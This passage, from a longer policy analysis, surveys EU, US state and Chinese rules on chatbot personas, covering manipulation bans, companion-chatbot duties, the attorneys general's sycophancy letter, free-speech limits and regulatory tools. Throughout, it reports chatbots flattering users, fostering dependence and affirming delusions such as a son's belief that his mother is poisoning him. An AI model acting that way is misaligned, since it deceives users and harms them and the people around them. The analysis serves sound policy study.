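The EU, several American states and China now have rules that affect personas. None of these rules stops an adult from choosing a warm, blunt or sarcastic assistant, and most protect users rather than the people around them.

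### Europe's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, break the main ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
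- these techniques aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to "that person, another person or group of persons".

The words "another person" could cover the brother. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that incites violence against a minority, and a companion app that makes users so dependent that they may harm themselves or others. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Commission thinks authorities applying this ban should also count harm to people who never used the system, such as when a chatbot's hate speech radicalizes users who then attack someone.

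The ban can cover manipulation that nobody intended. According to the guidelines, a system can learn to manipulate from training on people's ratings, which is also how assistants learn to flatter. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the company took suitable precautions.

Even so, the ban would rarely help the brother. A few cold months between relatives would probably not count as significant harm, though losing a job over a false accusation might. The Commission also wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

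Consent is a bigger obstacle. The guidelines distinguish manipulation, which is mostly covert, from lawful persuasion, which people know about and can freely accept. Their example of lawful persuasion is a language course that uses subliminal techniques with its students' informed agreement. The ban can still apply if someone knows about a technique and cannot resist it, but a man who typed "take my side" has presumably agreed to be influenced. The ban therefore seems to fit a persona that software learned from old chats better than one the user asked for. That makes sense as protection for the user, but the brother never agreed to anything, and harm to him counts under this ban only if the system has also impaired the user's judgement.

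National authorities enforce the ban. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them, including people affected by a product they have never used. The Act places these duties on companies and professional users, so the man breaks no rule by using his assistant for a family quarrel.

A regulation published in July 2026 added prohibitions to Article 5 that apply from 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover apps that produce fake nude images and child sexual abuse material (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). These bans protect third parties from images, not from personas.

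### American laws on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots". These are systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Customer service bots and most smart speakers are exempt. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may also cover general-purpose assistants, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out.

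Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and protect them from sexually explicit material. The law does not mention flattery or agreement.

Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation may sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That wording does not limit lawsuits to users, so a bereaved parent might be able to sue. But the injury must come from a breach of the duties above, and none of them prohibits a chatbot from, for example, calling someone's brother a thief.

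Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). The Oregon and Washington laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, come closest to regulating agreeableness, though only for minors. Oregon prohibits replies that simulate emotional dependence. Washington restricts excessive praise and replies that isolate a child from family or encourage the child to keep things from trusted adults. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Washington's law doesn't define "excessive praise", so companies will have to guess what counts.

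Connecticut and Rhode Island protect third parties most clearly. Every state covered in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) requires a procedure for users who talk about harming themselves, but these two extend it to users who talk about harming others or about imminent violence. Their rule resembles Mill's corn dealer example because it depends on the situation and does not restrict the persona.

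Most of these laws focus on protecting users from themselves and contain little about harm to others, which is the reverse of what the harm principle would prioritize. But they mostly protect children and people in a crisis, and the usual objections to paternalism are weakest for these groups.

### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, wrote to 13 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They complained of "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (quoted in Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*). They wanted safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings, and asked the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026 (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025)).

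The letter argues that existing laws apply, because states require companies to warn users of risks and not to market defective products. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains that the attorneys general treat sycophantic replies as "dark patterns", a term usually applied to website designs that trick people into choices they didn't mean to make. The letter is not itself a law, but companies that ignore it risk civil and possibly criminal cases.

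The letter is mostly about protecting users, especially children. But the incidents it lists include the killing of Suzanne Adams and, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025), cases of domestic violence.

Sycophancy and delusion call for different kinds of judgement. The letter defines a sycophantic output as one from a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, and a court could look for evidence of that in how the company trained the model. Calling an output delusional requires deciding what is true, which is easy when a chatbot agrees that a mother is poisoning her son through his car's vents, and much harder when it agrees with an unpopular theory about an election.

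### China's rules

China has gone furthest, with rules on human-like AI services that five government bodies published in April 2026 and that took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that Article 8 prohibits "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependency and damaging users' real relationships. The law firm lists these as a single item, so it is unclear whether a service that flatters its users breaks the rule if nobody's relationships suffer. Either way, the regulators recognized that an agreeable persona can harm a user's relationships with the people close to him.

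The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exempt work assistants, question-and-answer tools and customer service, so they might not protect a man who asks a work assistant about his brother, or the brother himself. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members. Companies must give elderly users safety warnings and guidance on healthy use.

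Companies must send the authorities a safety assessment before launching such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that a service has filed its assessment before they list it. The authorities can order a company to stop providing the service, but fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

Article 8 contains the world's most direct legal rule against flattery. It also forbids insulting or defaming others, which would help the brother. But it forbids content that spreads rumours, incites "group confrontation", promotes "historical nihilism" or violates socialist core values as well. An official could use several of these clauses to stop a chatbot from agreeing with a critic of the government, so there is a risk that the state will favour its own opinions.

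Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("value embedding and procedural defence"), compares a draft of these rules with the laws of New York and California. Xin argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide what kind of intimacy they want from it, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach treats users as vulnerable and considers the risks within a network of relationships and social values. In economists' terms, it treats real relationships as a merit good, which the state may promote regardless of what users prefer. It also takes third parties more seriously, because relationships involve other people.

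### Free speech in the United States

American courts test laws like these against the First Amendment, which restricts governments, not companies. OpenAI may forbid ChatGPT to agree with a political claim, but a legislature that ordered OpenAI to impose that rule would almost certainly lose in court.

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot says. The leading ruling so far is a federal court's May 2025 decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* reports that the court let claims of negligence and defective design go ahead. The court did not rule out a free-speech defence later, and left open whether the claims would infringe the chatbot's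 speech or its listeners' rights.

A federal law known as Section 230 protects websites from most liability for what their users post. An AI company might want the same protection for its chatbot's replies, but it can hardly argue that a reply is both its own protected expression and someone else's words. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a social media company's recommendations were expressive activity and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) argues that AI companies' ability to shape a bot's voice undermines any claim that they merely pass on other people's content.

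A persona setting complicates this, because the user helps shape the voice. A New York court let *Nazario v. ByteDance* proceed because the company had allegedly targeted content at users by age, which the court distinguished from promoting content that matches users' expressed interests. By analogy, a company might have a slightly better defence for a persona the user typed in than for one it inferred from the user's age or mood. Courts have not yet tested this with chatbots.

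Even if a machine has no rights, its user may have a right to hear it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, not those of the foreign governments that sent it. Ben could make a similar argument for his flattering assistant, and his argument would be strongest if he used the assistant to discuss politics.

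In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A chatbot that tells a drunk man outside his brother's door to go in and hit his brother might meet this test, although a court would have to decide what "directed to" means for software. The test would almost certainly not cover a chatbot that spends months confirming a man's fears about his mother, because it never urges an immediate crime.

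That is one reason the families' lawyers rely on product liability. If the defect is the way a company built its persona, a court can compare that design with a safer one instead of asking whether each sentence was incitement. This seems reasonable for a product that a company tests and adjusts before selling. But it could also let plaintiffs get around the First Amendment if the design's only fault was that people found the persona's opinions persuasive.

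### What each tool costs the user

Legislators have a choice of tools, which take very different amounts of choice away from adults.

| Tool | Example | What an adult user loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | California's notice that a chatbot is AI | Almost nothing |
| Testing | China's safety assessments | Nothing directly, though new personas may arrive later |
| Safer default | None of these laws sets one for adults | The effort of switching |
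| Age limit | China's ban on virtual partners for minors | Some privacy, if he has to prove his age |
| Liability | California's right to sue | Any persona that companies withdraw out of caution |
| Ban | Europe's ban on manipulation | Whatever the law bans, however much he wants it |

Disclosure helps users more than it helps other people. The labels that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested did not make participants significantly more willing to make amends. The notices that American states require may still stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but they probably won't lead many users to apologize.

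Testing places little burden on users and could help third parties a lot, because a company has to look for a problem before it can fix it. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former federal officials, lists questions a regulator could ask a company, such as which measures of sycophancy it uses before a release, whether longer memory makes its replies more extreme, whether it has compared sycophantic and ordinary versions to see which keeps more subscribers, and whether it will publish the results. But the questions about complaints cover only complaints from users. A better rule would also require companies to test conversations about someone who isn't present, such as the colleague whom a team lead accuses in Pulipaka and colleagues' scenarios.

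A law on defaults could avoid judging anyone's opinions. For example, it could bar companies from making their most agreeable persona the default for new users. A company would only have to rank its own personas, and Ben could still switch to the most agreeable one in a few seconds. The harm argument and the merit-good argument both support such a rule, since it would reduce effects on others and leave informed users free to choose. It would have little effect on people determined to be flattered.

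The main reason for age limits is the child's own good, though a teenager's classmates might benefit too. How much the limits burden adults depends on how companies identify children. California's duties apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor. Oregon's also apply if the company has reason to believe so, which may lead companies to infer every user's age from what they write.

In principle, liability is the best way to deal with harm to others, because the company pays for harm it would otherwise ignore and nobody has to approve personas in advance. But it can also make companies too cautious. Suppose a million users each value a persona at $5 a year, and the company earns $1 of that from each. If the persona causes 20 injuries that cost $100,000 each, its benefits of $5 million exceed the harm of $2 million. Yet a company liable for the full $2 million would withdraw the persona,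 because it earns only $1 million. If a $300,000 safeguard prevented 15 of the injuries, the company would pay $800,000 and keep both the persona and the safeguard. Liability therefore works well where cheap safeguards exist and victims can prove what caused their injuries, which someone who loses a friend because of a chatbot's one-sided advice can seldom do.

A ban needs the strongest justification, and whether it is justified depends largely on how narrow it is. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, among other things (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it was so broad that it might have ended children's use of such chatbots altogether, according to DLA Piper (2025). Almost any chatbot could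 foreseeably say something terrible once in ten million conversations. A ban on urging a user to hurt a particular person would take away nothing users have a right to, so it is easier to justify than a ban on agreeable personas, which would deprive millions of people of something they like, mostly because of what a few of them might do.

### Would the state decide what is true?

If a legislature went further and required assistants to challenge users' false beliefs, someone would have to decide which beliefs are false. A government agency with that job would become an arbiter of truth, and its list of false beliefs could change with each election. American courts are wary of giving government this role, even when the facts can easily be checked. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal.

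Dropping the word "false" would not help, because an assistant that had to challenge every belief would have to argue with a mother who thinks vaccines are safe.

One argument for letting governments restrict false claims by AI personalities is that courts already decide what is true in some cases, such as whether a seller lied about a product or whether an accusation of theft was slander. Few people regard this as state control of opinion. These cases involve specific claims that could harm someone, and both sides can present evidence. A rule against assistants presenting unsupported accusations as established fact would stay close to that tradition, unlike a rule about what they may say on immigration or abortion.

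Another reply is that a law can regulate how an assistant treats its user's story without deciding whether the story is true. It could require the assistant to ask what the brother might say, or to mention that it has heard only one side. This would still be compelled speech, a concern Joshi also raised about requiring several perspectives. But "I have heard only your account" is a statement of fact, and American courts have allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial statements in advertising. It is uncertain whether they would extend this to a private conversation.

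A regulator can measure sycophancy without knowing who is right. Suppose it picks 100 quarrels in which the two sides can't both be right, and has each side describe the quarrel to the same assistant in a separate conversation. At most 100 of the 200 people are right, so if the assistant sides with 140 of them, at least 40 of those endorsements are undeserved.

The test would miss some kinds of bias. An assistant that always sided with employers against employees would endorse exactly 100 people and look perfectly fair, as would one that picked a side by tossing a coin. A government could also choose quarrels that made a disfavoured company look bad. It would be safer for an independent body to choose the quarrels, and for the law to require companies to publish their scores without setting a score they must reach.
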